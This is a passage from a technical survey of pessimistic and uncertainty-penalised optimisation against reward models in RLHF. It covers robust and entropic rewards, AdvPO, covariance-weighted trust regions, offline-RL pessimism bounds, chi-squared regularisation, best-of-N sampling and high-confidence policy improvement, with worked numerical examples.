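The robust derivation imagines an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q but pays for departing from p. The effective reward is

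r_rob = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the definition of KL(Q‖Q*) and multiplying by β gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) = β · KL(Q‖Q*) − β · ln Z.

Only the KL term on the right depends on Q. It is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

r_rob = −β · ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

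This is the entropic criterion with k = 1/β, applied to one response's reward instead of a policy's return. For a normal distribution, the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β and its penalty adds back σ²/(2β), which leaves μ − σ²/(2β). This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β), so at β = 1 it again gives A a probability of 20%.

This argument uses two coefficients, one for the policy's distance from π₀ and one for the adversary's distance from p. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and call the resulting λ a principled default. The derivation also holds when they differ, and the default can be extreme. In the 2024 preprint, Banerjee and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.2 for ordinary PPO. With λ = 0.2, the default penalty would be 2.5σ², so raising a response's variance from 3 to 4 would lower its score by 2.5 points. The optimiser divides the score by 0.2 and exponentiates, so this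 reduction would cut the response's weight by a factor of about 270,000.

### From the mean to the minimum

The robust formula connects the ensemble rules. As the adversary's coefficient β grows, the penalty keeps the adversary closer to p, and r_rob approaches the mean. As β shrinks, r_rob approaches the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's score. With K members, r_rob is never below that score and exceeds it by at most β · ln K.

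UWO is exact only for normal distributions. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ensemble in which eight of ten models score a response highly and two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 5 and the two give it 0. The mean is then 4 and the sample variance is 4.44. At β = 10, the exact formula and the normal approximation both give 3.78. At β = 1, they give 1.58 and 1.78. At β = 0.25, the exact formula gives 0.40, but the approximation gives −4.9, far below any score in the ensemble.

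The general expansion shows what the approximation leaves out:

r_rob = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here κ₃ measures asymmetry and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. A response that might be disastrous has a negative κ₃, so it should receive a larger penalty than one based on variance alone. If the lower tail is heavy enough, the average of exp(−r/β) is infinite. In that case, Hahami and colleagues suggest using a quantile-based measure such as CVaR instead.

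Despite these limits, they recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about asymmetry or tails. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With K models, its typical relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to the penalty as well as to the mean. Some responses have a low sample variance only because a few models happened to agree, and the optimiser will favour them.

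### The average variance and the variance of the average

Penalising each response by λ times its reward variance subtracts λ · Σ_y π(y)σ²(y) from the policy's objective, which is λ times the average variance of the responses. This penalty is linear in the policy's probabilities, whereas the variance of the policy's average reward is quadratic in them: it equals πᵀΣπ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards.

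The difference is that errors can cancel. If a policy spreads its probability equally over 100 responses with independent error variances of 4, the average variance is 4, but the variance of the average is 0.04. If all 100 errors are identical, both numbers are 4. In general,

πᵀΣπ ≤ (Σ_y π(y)σ(y))² ≤ Σ_y π(y)σ²(y),

where the left inequality holds because no correlation exceeds one, and the right one because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Errors also cancel across prompts. A reward model that makes unrelated mistakes on different prompts does little harm to the policy's overall return, while one that overrates long answers everywhere can do a lot. A quadratic penalty separates these cases if Σ contains the correlations. A linear penalty treats them alike.

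The linear penalty is much easier to use than the quadratic one, because a training program can compute it for one sampled response at a time and pass the result to any reinforcement-learning algorithm. The quadratic penalty for a response depends on what else the policy does.

The choice of baseline also matters because UWO and the entropic reward penalise uncertainty in the policy's absolute reward, whereas degradation risk concerns the gain over the reference policy. The variance of this gain is dᵀΣd, where d = π − π₀. The table compares the methods on the example. In two rows, the objective is the average estimated reward minus half the variance of the return (in one row) or of the gain (in the other), with the KL penalty kept at β = 1. The risk shown is the Bayesian degradation risk under a flat prior.

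| Method | Probability of A | Degradation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 62% | 40% |
| Variance of the gain | 56% | 40% |
| Variance of the return | 34% | 60% |
| Entropic reward, or UWO with λ = 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| Ensemble minimum, ten models | 14% | 60% |

The cautious policies that move away from A have a higher degradation risk than the vanilla policy. The reference already gives A half the time, so moving away from A does worse than the reference if A is better than B. A is estimated to be better by half a point, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so this is more likely than not. The policy that penalises the variance of the gain still moves towards A, but by a smaller step than the vanilla policy.

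This example is unfavourable to the per-response penalties. A language model's reference policy may rarely produce the responses whose scores are least certain. In that case, the penalty can remove little probability from those responses, and it mainly stops the optimiser from adding more. But lowering the reward for uncertain responses does not by itself protect against performing worse than the reference policy.

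### AdvPO penalises the policy's average

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvPO, a method that uses a quadratic form in training language models. It starts from a single reward model, which turns a prompt x and response y into a vector of features, e(x, y). The model's last layer multiplies these features by a vector of weights, φ, to give the score φᵀe(x, y). Zhang, Ton and colleagues treat the features as reliable and the weights as uncertain.

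The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the trained weights φ̂,

(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b²,

where M sums the products e·eᵀ over the responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data contain often and wide in the others. AdvPO then looks for the policy with the best worst case over these weights. It measures reward relative to a set of reference responses, so the policy matters only through the gap in average features,

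g = E_π[e(x, y)] − E_ref[e(x, y)].

The lowest value of gᵀφ over the ellipsoid is gᵀφ̂ − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), and AdvPO maximises this minus the usual KL penalty. The worst case uses one set of weights for the whole policy, so it cannot have the reward model overrating a feature in one response and underrating the same feature in another. If half of the responses have a feature gap of v and the other half a gap of −v, the errors cancel and AdvPO applies no uncertainty penalty.

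When the reference responses come from π₀, this is equivalent to penalising √(dᵀΣd) with Σ(y, y′) = e(y)ᵀM⁻¹e(y′). The correlations come from the features, so the method needs no ensemble. During training, the method subtracts b · e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g) from each response's reward. This correction is large for responses that would move the policy further in an uncertain direction it has already taken, and it becomes a bonus for responses that would move the policy back.

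Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than penalising each response separately. Their proof uses the triangle inequality, by which the length of an average vector is at most the average of the vectors' lengths. The proof compares AdvPO with a penalty of b standard deviations on each response. The ensemble methods they cite instead subtract a multiple of the variance, and developers can set the coefficient as low as they like. A policy that is less conservative at the same b is also not necessarily better.

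Their experiments come closer to testing that. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to compare responses, and human annotators where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. Against a policy that used the same feature-based uncertainty but penalised each response, AdvPO won 36% and lost 24.5% of comparisons on the Anthropic prompts, and won 67% and lost 30% on the summaries. However, AdvPO also used good reference responses, which the other policy did not. On the summaries, AdvPO won 74% and lost 17% of comparisons against a version without the references, so much of its advantage there may come from the references rather than from the quadratic penalty.

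The matrix M can also understate uncertainty, because it adds up the features of each response separately, while preference data carry information only about differences between two responses. If both responses in every pair are long, the comparisons provide no information about the value of length, yet M implies little uncertainty about the weight on length. Zhang and colleagues choose b² from the values 1, 5, 10 and 15 according to how training behaves, so in practice b does not have its theoretical meaning.

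### Weighting the trust region by the covariance

In the July 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues begin with a lower confidence bound for the whole policy,

maximise Rᵀd − β · √(dᵀΣd).

This bound has the same form as AdvPO's objective, but Σ is diagonal because the errors are assumed to be independent. The theorem states that the bound's highest value is unlikely to exceed the highest true gain. The proof limits the total error in the rewards of N prompt-response pairs, which implies that the result holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−β²/N). The 2024 preprint and the July 2025 paper print the fraction upside down, as N/β². In that form, the result would be certain to hold even with no penalty, which contradicts the optimiser's curse. With the corrected formula, 90% confidence for N = 100 requires β to be about 15, and the required β grows with the square root of N.

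Like value at risk, this bound is proportional to the length of the step, so the best choice is either to stay at the reference or to move as far as the other constraints allow. The July 2025 paper replaces the penalty with a constraint:

maximise Rᵀπ subject to (π − π₀)ᵀΣ(π − π₀) ≤ ε.

The designer is free to choose the radius ε, and the policy now moves to the edge of the region however weak the evidence is. The choice of ε therefore sets the length of the move, while the covariance controls only its direction.

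The solution for one prompt follows from a Lagrangian with a multiplier c for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. While no probability reaches zero,

d ∝ Σ⁻¹(R − c·1), with c = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹R) / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1),

where 1 is a vector of ones. With independent errors, each probability changes in proportion to (R(y) − c)/σ²(y), and c is the average reward weighted by 1/σ². The proof in the 2024 preprint leaves out the multiplier and obtains Σ⁻¹R, whose entries generally do not sum to zero. The revision includes one such constant for each prompt, and proves that this direction has the lowest degradation risk among quadratic trust regions.

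With only two responses, the policy moves towards the one with the higher estimate, so the covariance doesn't affect the direction. If we add a response C with an estimated reward of 2 and a variance of 0.25, again with a uniform reference, the weighted average c is 2.27 and the probabilities of A, B and C change in the ratio 0.18 : 0.91 : −1.09. The policy still raises A a little, but it mostly moves probability from C to B, whose estimates are reliable. Its Bayesian degradation risk is 21%, compared with 33% for the vanilla policy at β = 1, which mainly raises A. The entropic policy takes so much probability away from A that its risk is 59%.

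### The closed form of 2024 and 2025

Developers usually limit KL divergence rather than a quadratic distance, so the 2024 preprint and the July 2025 paper also put the variance inside the KL constraint:

maximise E_π[R(x, y)] subject to E_π[σ²(x, y) · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] ≤ ε.

Both texts give the solution as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y))).

This formula is wrong unless the variance is the same for every response to a prompt, or a multiplier takes one particular value. The two-response example shows the error. The reference policy satisfies the constraint for every ε ≥ 0, because its log-ratio to itself is zero everywhere. The objective counts only estimated reward, and A has the higher estimate, so the solution must give A at least the 50% that the reference policy gives it. The printed formula gives A a weight of exp(0.75/β) and B a weight of exp(10/β), which favours B for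 every β and makes A's probability about 0.01% at β = 1.

The correct first-order condition for one prompt, with a multiplier β for the constraint and c for the sum of the probabilities, is

R(y) − βσ²(y) · [ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] − c = 0.

Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((R(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1).

In the ordinary KL problem, σ² is the same for every response, so the factor exp(−c/(βσ²)) cancels when the policy is normalised. When the variances differ, c is divided by σ²(y), so the factor varies between responses and does not cancel. The proof in the 2024 preprint drops this factor by dividing the expression inside the expectation by βσ²(x, y). This changes the optimisation problem because the divisor varies between responses, whereas dividing the whole objective by a constant would not.

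The printed formula also depends on the arbitrary constant in the reward. Subtracting 3 from both rewards gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.5. At β = 1, the weights become exp(0) for A and exp(−2) for B, and the probability of A rises from 0.01% to 88%. Two reward models that predict the same preferences would therefore produce opposite policies. The July 2025 paper's comparison with the Sharpe ratio fails here too, because that ratio uses excess returns and the formula has no baseline.

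### What the weighted KL term penalises

The constraint itself has an odd property, apart from the mistake in its solution. For a small change d from the reference,

Σ_y σ²(y)π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) ≈ Σ_y σ²(y)d(y) + ½ Σ_y σ²(y)d(y)²/π₀(y).

The quadratic sum is a reasonable trust region, because it penalises changes in probability more where the variance is high. The linear sum is the change in the average variance, which is UWO's penalty. It vanishes in ordinary KL divergence, because the changes in probability sum to zero. It remains in the weighted divergence, which can be negative, so the reference policy no longer minimises it. If the weighted divergence is subtracted from the reward with β = 1, the exact solution gives A a probability of 23%. Even if A and B had equal rewards, A would get only 20%.

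Adding Σ_y σ²(y)(π₀(y) − π(y)) to the weighted term removes the linear part. The result is zero at the reference and positive elsewhere, and the solution becomes

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((R(y) − c)/(βσ²(y))),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example it gives A 56%, as did the penalty on the variance of the gain.

PPO may reach this solution by accident. The 2024 preprint trains language models with the adjusted reward R − βσ · ln(π/π₀), using the standard deviation where its theorem has the variance, and the July 2025 paper uses R − σ² · ln(π/π₀). PPO programs usually treat the adjusted reward of a sampled response as a constant when computing gradients. A fully flexible policy stops changing under such updates when every response has the same adjusted reward, c. Solving R − σ² · ln(π/π₀) = c for π gives the corrected formula at β = 1. The language-model experiments in the two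 texts therefore do not depend on the faulty closed form.

### The centred score

The revision drops the closed form and gives the optimiser a centred score instead. With independent errors it is

S(y) = (R(y) − c)/σ²(y),

where c is again the average of the rewards weighted by 1/σ². Subtracting 3 from every reward also lowers c by 3, so the score does not change. In the two-response example, c is 2.53 and the scores are +0.118 for A and −0.118 for B. With only two responses, the scores are always plus and minus (R_A − R_B)/(σ_A² + σ_B²), the estimated difference divided by its variance.

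In their revision, Banerjee and colleagues use the score S in Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO). They show that an optimiser whose trust region uses another matrix G still moves in the direction S if it maximises GS instead of the reward. For small steps under a KL limit, G is diagonal with entries 1/π₀, so the transformed reward is the score divided by the response's reference probability. This division gives a larger signal to responses that the reference rarely gives, whose probabilities the KL limit would otherwise keep from changing much.

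The score is sensitive to errors in c. A language model has too many possible responses to average over, so a developer must estimate c from a sample. An error in c shifts each score by an amount proportional to 1/σ², so the scores of the most reliable responses change the most. If the estimate of c in the example is 0.07 too low, B's score rises above A's.

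## When does pessimism provably beat trusting the estimates?

The theorem of Banerjee and colleagues compares how often two policies fail to improve on their starting point. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a method has to learn from a fixed dataset and can't collect more, usually prove a different kind of guarantee. They pick a comparator policy π_c, often the best policy that exists, and bound the gap in true reward,

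V(π_c, r*) − V(π̂, r*),

where π̂ is the policy that the method learns. A bound of 0.1 means that π̂ earns at most 0.1 less than the comparator. The case for pessimism then has two parts. One is an upper bound on the gap of a pessimistic method. The other is a problem, or instance, on which the gap of the greedy policy stays large. The greedy policy is the vanilla policy with no limit on how far it may move.

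### A rarely tried option with a lucky score

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a bandit in which the best arm always pays 0.5. Every other arm pays 1 with probability 25% and nothing otherwise. Suppose the data contain 100 trials of the best arm and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten paid 1. In that case, the greedy rule picks an arm worth only 0.25 on average, because its single trial gave it an estimate of 1.

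A lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

b(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where A is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of trials of arm a, and δ is the accepted chance that some estimate misses its true value by more than its penalty. With 11 arms and δ = 5%, the penalty is 1.74 for an arm with one trial and 0.17 for an arm with 100. The lucky arm now scores −0.74 and the best arm 0.33. A bad arm would need seven trials, all of them wins, to overtake the best arm, and seven wins in a row have a probability of about 0.006%.

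The greedy rule can still fail on a larger dataset. In the formal version of the example there are N trials but N³ arms, and the best arm receives 91% of the trials. Almost all the remaining trials go to arms that are each tried only once. Each of these arms gives a reward of either zero or slightly more than the best arm's, with equal probability. At N = 500, about 45 trials go to these arms, so at least one of them will almost certainly look better than the best arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any N of at least 500 and any gap below 0.3, there is an instance where the greedy rule's expected gap is at least that large. The proof needs the number of arms to grow with N, because with a fixed set of arms, more trials eventually correct every estimate. This condition is reasonable for language models, since possible responses far outnumber the responses in any dataset.

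The proof for the lower confidence bound is short. Suppose every estimate r̂(a) lies within b(a) of the true reward r(a), which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let c be the comparator arm and â the arm with the highest lower bound. Then

r(c) ≤ [r̂(c) − b(c)] + 2b(c) ≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(c) ≤ r(â) + 2b(c).

The middle step holds because no arm has a higher lower bound than â. The gap is therefore at most 2b(c), which is 0.35 in the example. For the greedy rule, the same reasoning gives a bound of b(c) + b(â). This can be as large as 1.92, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The pessimistic bound depends only on the comparator's uncertainty, while the greedy bound also includes the uncertainty of the chosen arm, and the greedy rule tends to choose arms with large errors.

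Coverage matters so much in these theorems because the comparator arm's penalty depends on it. If that arm makes up a share μ of N trials, its penalty shrinks roughly like √(1/(μN)). Rashidinejad and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the largest ratio, across options, of the policy's probability of choosing an option to that option's probability in the data. Guarantees for pessimistic methods require this ratio to be small only for the comparator, while standard guarantees for greedy methods require it to be small for every policy the method could have chosen.

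### The step that removes overestimation

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to problems with many steps and isolate the error that pessimism removes. In the one-step case, let R(y) be the score that the method maximises and let ι(y) = r*(y) − R(y) be its error. The gap then splits exactly into three parts:

V(π_c, r*) − V(π̂, r*) = −E_π̂[ι] + E_πc[ι] + (E_πc[R] − E_π̂[R]).

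The bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises R. If the estimates are unbiased, the comparator's term E_πc[ι] is zero on average, because the comparator doesn't depend on the data. The remaining term, −E_π̂[ι], is the amount by which the method overestimates its own policy, and it tends to be positive because of the optimiser's curse, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation.

Now let R = r̂ − Γ, where the penalty Γ(y) is at least as large as the error of the estimate r̂(y) for every response. Then

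−ι(y) = r̂(y) − Γ(y) − r*(y) ≤ 0

for every y, so the overestimation term can't be positive whichever responses the policy favours. The cost appears in the comparator's term, where ι = r* − r̂ + Γ ≤ 2Γ. Together these give

V(π_c, r*) − V(π̂, r*) ≤ 2 · E_πc[Γ].

With several steps, the bound adds up the penalties along the comparator's path. Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method has a better worst-case rate, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

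Overestimation does no harm when all options are equally good, as in Smith and Winkler's example. Removing overestimation improves the choice only when errors would otherwise rank a worse option above a better one.

The proof also requires Γ to exceed the error on all responses at once, which the spread of a reward-model ensemble may not do. If heads on the same frozen base model share a mistake, −ι can be positive, and the guarantee no longer applies.

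### From rewards to comparisons

Reward models learn from preferences rather than observed rewards. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is θᵀe(x, y), with known features e and unknown weights θ, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ gives the usual reward model, θ̂ᵀe(x, y), and the greedy policy picks the response y that maximises it.

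How much the data reveal about θ depends on the matrix

Λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (eᵢ − eᵢ′)(eᵢ − eᵢ′)ᵀ,

where eᵢ and eᵢ′ are the features of the two responses in comparison i. Unlike AdvPO's matrix, Λ contains only differences between responses.

Like AdvPO, the pessimistic policy maximises its lowest reward over an ellipsoid of weights,

θ̂ᵀg − f · √(gᵀΛ⁻¹g), with g = E_π[e] − v.

Here v is a fixed reference vector, and f shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of features. When Λ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal. They prove that, with high probability, the gap to a comparator is at most a constant times f · √(g_cᵀΛ⁻¹g_c), where g_c is the comparator's g. The square root is the coverage term, which is small when people have often compared responses that differ in the way the comparator differs from v.

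The vector v matters because preference data determine rewards only up to a constant. Suppose the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so it has no bearing on the choice and its weight can't be estimated from comparisons between them. The coverage term of the response (1, 1) is infinite with v = 0 but equals 1 with v = (1, 0).

Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy can fail with four responses and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

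| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Response 2 is one point worse than response 3, but under the Bradley-Terry formula it has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If it wins and n is large, the estimated first weight is almost certainly positive. The greedy policy then picks response 1 or 2, whose reward is at least one point lower than response 4's. The greedy policy's expected gap is about 0.27 for large n, and it doesn't shrink as n grows because all further comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. Zhu and colleagues prove a gap of at least 0.1. They state this bound for every n > 1, although the printed proof uses n > 500.

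The data cover response 4 well even though it never appears in them, because its features equal the difference between those of responses 1 and 2, which people compared n − 1 times. With v = 0, its coverage term is √(n/(n − 1)), while the terms for responses 1 and 2 grow like √n. Each penalty is the coverage term multiplied by f, so the penalty on response 4 vanishes as n grows and the other two do not. The pessimistic policy's gap therefore shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues add a matching lower bound, which shows that no method has a better worst-case rate over problems with a given limit on the coverage term.

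These results depend heavily on the reward function being linear, which allows comparisons of two responses to reveal the value of a third. For nonlinear reward functions, such as neural networks, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues derive includes a term that remains however much data there is, and they leave removing it as an open problem. They suggest that practitioners already approximate pessimism by keeping the policy close to the original model.

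### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual way of keeping the policy close does not work as pessimism. They assume that the responses in the preference data come from π₀ and measure coverage by

C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

This average ratio determines how badly a reward model's errors can carry over to a new policy. If u(y) is the error of a score, then E_π[u] = E_π₀[(π/π₀) · u], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

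|E_π[u]| ≤ √( C(π) · E_π₀[u²] ).

The coefficient C(π) equals 1 + 2χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, defined as half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over responses drawn from π₀. Limiting the chi-squared divergence therefore limits this error, but limiting the KL divergence is not enough.

Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 10 points and scores everything else correctly, and π₀ gives that response once in a million times. The root-mean-square error on responses from π₀ is only 0.01, so an ordinary test set probably wouldn't reveal the problem. A policy that gives the response 10% of the time overestimates its own reward by 1 point. Its KL divergence from π₀ is just 1.06, but C(π) is about 10,000. The inequality's upper bound on the error is therefore 1.0, equal to the actual overestimate.

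The chi-squared divergence is closely related to the trust region that Banerjee and colleagues weight by the reward covariance. For one prompt, 2χ² equals the sum of (π − π₀)²/π₀ over responses. If the data are random draws from π₀, the variance of the estimated reward for response y is roughly proportional to 1/π₀(y), because rarer responses appear less often. If the errors are also independent, the chi-squared divergence is the covariance-weighted distance, up to a constant. KL divergence agrees with the chi-squared divergence for small steps but grows much more slowly for large steps towards rare responses. If the preference data came from another model, neither divergence from π₀ would measure the uncertainty correctly.

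Under a KL penalty, the ratio π/π₀ can reach about exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the range of the rewards. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the ratio to about 1 + R_max/β. For example, if a response with probability one in a million under π₀ scores 10, everything else scores 0 and β is 0.5, the KL policy gives that response 99.8% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 0.002%.

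The cautious policy is equally restrained when the high score is correct, and then it loses nearly all of the ten points. This is consistent with the theory, because a comparator that relies on such a rare response has a very large C(π_c), which makes the guarantee relative to that comparator too weak to be useful.

Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and treats β · ln(π/π₀) as the reward of a response. Their method, χPO, replaces ln z by z + ln z, where z = π/π₀, and clips extreme differences. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and the policy then no longer determines the reward. For a suitable β, the gap to a comparator is at most proportional to

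√( C(π_c) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies that the method can choose from. Existing bounds for DPO instead depend on the worst-covered policy in the set.

The result applies to general sets of policies, so it is more relevant to language models than the linear theory, but it still needs substantial assumptions. People must choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy set must contain the best policy under the penalised objective. The bound also has a factor of exp(2R_max), about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so it describes how the gap shrinks but not how many comparisons a developer needs. The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, which the developer doesn't know. One fixed β works for all comparators at once, but the bound then scales with C(π_c) instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences need not come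 from any reward function, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage.

### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also optimise without training by using best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from π₀ and returns the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is among the N samples, so its probability of being returned is at most N times its probability under π₀. Hence C(π) ≤ N, and by the inequality above the overestimate is at most √N · ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from π₀.

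*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) contains a lower bound with the same growth. On a constructed instance, the gap to the best policy exceeds

(1 − e⁻³) · √(Nε²/32) ≈ 0.17 · √N · ε.

The instance includes a bad response with a reference probability of at least 3/N, so more than 95% of batches of N samples contain it. The instance changes with N, but a fixed example behaves similarly. If a response with an inflated score has a one-in-a-million probability, 16 samples will almost never include it, but three million samples will include it 95% of the time.

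Drawing more samples therefore optimises harder against the reward model, much as lowering β does in training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes an alternative, inference-time pessimism, which applies a chi-squared penalty to the choice among samples. The penalty caps the ratio π/π₀ at a level that depends on β rather than N, so a developer can draw more samples without exposing the choice to ever rarer errors in the reward model.

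### Three rules with the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the claim that pessimism is the optimal way to learn from fixed data. They study bandits in which arm i has nᵢ trials, and rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

r̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic, so it favours arms with little data. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for fixed numbers of trials, all three rules have the lowest possible worst-case gap, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too far from zero.

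An invented case with two arms shows why. Arm 1 has 100 trials and arm 2 has one, each trial has normal noise with standard deviation 1, and one arm is truly half a point better than the other. With α = −2, 0 and 2, the expected gaps are:

| Rule | Arm 1 is better | Arm 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.006 | 0.45 |
| Greedy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Optimistic | 0.45 | 0.006 |

The pessimistic rule almost always picks arm 1, which works very well if arm 1 is better and badly if it isn't. The theorem is about the worst case over the arms' true values, and in that case the rarely tried arm can always be the best one. The rules otherwise differ only by constants and logarithms, which the theorem leaves out.

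This does not contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, who include only instances in which the best arm makes up at least a given share of the data. That restriction rules out the column where pessimism does badly. Zhu and colleagues similarly limit the coverage term of the best policy. Pessimism has the better guarantee in both papers because both assume that the data contain a good deal of information about the best option.

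Even with that assumption, pessimism is not always the best rule. If the best arm makes up more than half of the trials, a rule that picks the most frequent arm has a gap that shrinks exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound this gap by 0.003 for a share of two thirds and 100 trials. They also prove that no single setting of the lower confidence bound achieves the best rate both in this range and when the best arm is rarer. But with two or more contexts, which for a language model means two or more prompts, the lower confidence bound has the best worst-case rate, up to logarithms, for every level of coverage.

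### The criteria that favour pessimism

Because the plain worst case doesn't distinguish the rules, Xiao and colleagues look for a finer criterion. They first try comparing each rule, on every instance, with the best that any worst-case-optimal rule achieves there. No rule stays within a constant factor of that best on every instance, because rules biased towards either arm do very well when that arm is better, and no single rule can come within a constant factor of both.

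Xiao and colleagues then weight each instance by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. On this criterion, pessimism beats the greedy and optimistic rules. Its gap is at most a constant times √(ln n) times the estimation error, where n is the total number of trials. For the other two rules, they construct instances on which the ratio of the gap to the estimation error grows without limit, even after allowing for the logarithm.

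In the two-arm case, the average error of the sample mean is 0.08 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2. The gap is at most 0.57 times the error for the better arm under the pessimistic rule, 1.9 times under the greedy rule and 5.7 times under the optimistic rule. The criterion penalises a large gap more heavily when the data are more informative about the best arm. It closely matches the bound of 2b(c), so it is more a description of what pessimism achieves than an independent argument for pessimism.

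Xiao and colleagues also ask how often each rule has the best guarantee. The pessimistic bound is small if at least one good arm has many trials. The optimistic bound is small only if every arm worse than some good arm has many trials, and the greedy bound is small only if both conditions hold. If a random half of ten arms has many trials and the others have one each, the pessimistic bound is smaller than the optimistic one with probability at least 99.6%. This result compares upper bounds rather than actual gaps. In their simulations, however, the share of instances on which pessimism performed best also approached one as the number of arms grew. Pessimism's advantage should be larger still when the reference policy already writes competent text, because such a policy produces good responses more often than a random choice would.

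Pessimism cannot beat the greedy policy on average performance under a known prior. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a short proof. In each context, the greedy policy picks the action with the highest posterior mean reward, so no other policy, including the pessimistic one, can have a higher expected reward given the data. The same then holds after averaging over datasets. In the two-arm case, if each arm is equally likely to be better, the average gap is 0.15 for the greedy rule and 0.23 for the pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule does better only if arm 1 is the better arm more than about two thirds of the time. A Bayesian who believed that would already include it in the prior, and so would favour arm 1 without a separate penalty.

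## Can a method promise to do no worse than its reference policy?

A developer with a working language model may want assurance that a new policy is no worse than the reference policy, except with a small probability δ that the developer chooses. A policy can have a lower degradation risk than the vanilla policy without meeting this requirement. In the three-response example above, the variance-aware policy had a Bayesian degradation risk of 21%, compared with 33% for the vanilla policy. If every error were ten times as large, both policies would move as before, but their risks would rise to 47% and 48%. The variance-aware policy would still be the safer of the two, but it would have an almost even chance of being worse than the reference policy.

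A method can keep its failure rate below a chosen δ, however weak the evidence, only if it can return the reference policy unchanged. This makes the guarantee easy to satisfy, because a method that always returns the reference policy never does worse than it. A tie must also count as a success, whereas a tie counts as a failure in Banerjee and Gopalan's revision.

### A held-out test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum return and a δ. It calls an algorithm safe if the algorithm has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose true return is below the minimum. The paper's algorithm learns from past trajectories. It needs their returns and the probability of each action under the policy that took it.

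Suppose the reference policy π₀ produced all the trajectories. To estimate the return of a new policy π without running it, the algorithm multiplies each trajectory's return by a weight w, the ratio of the trajectory's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The average of these weighted returns, X₁, …, Xₙ, is an unbiased estimate of π's true return. The algorithm then computes a lower bound,

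mean of min(Xᵢ, c) − s · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s is the standard deviation of the capped values min(Xᵢ, c). Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so no Xᵢ is negative and the cap can only lower the average. The cap keeps a few huge weights from dominating the result, and the algorithm chooses it on a separate twentieth of the data.

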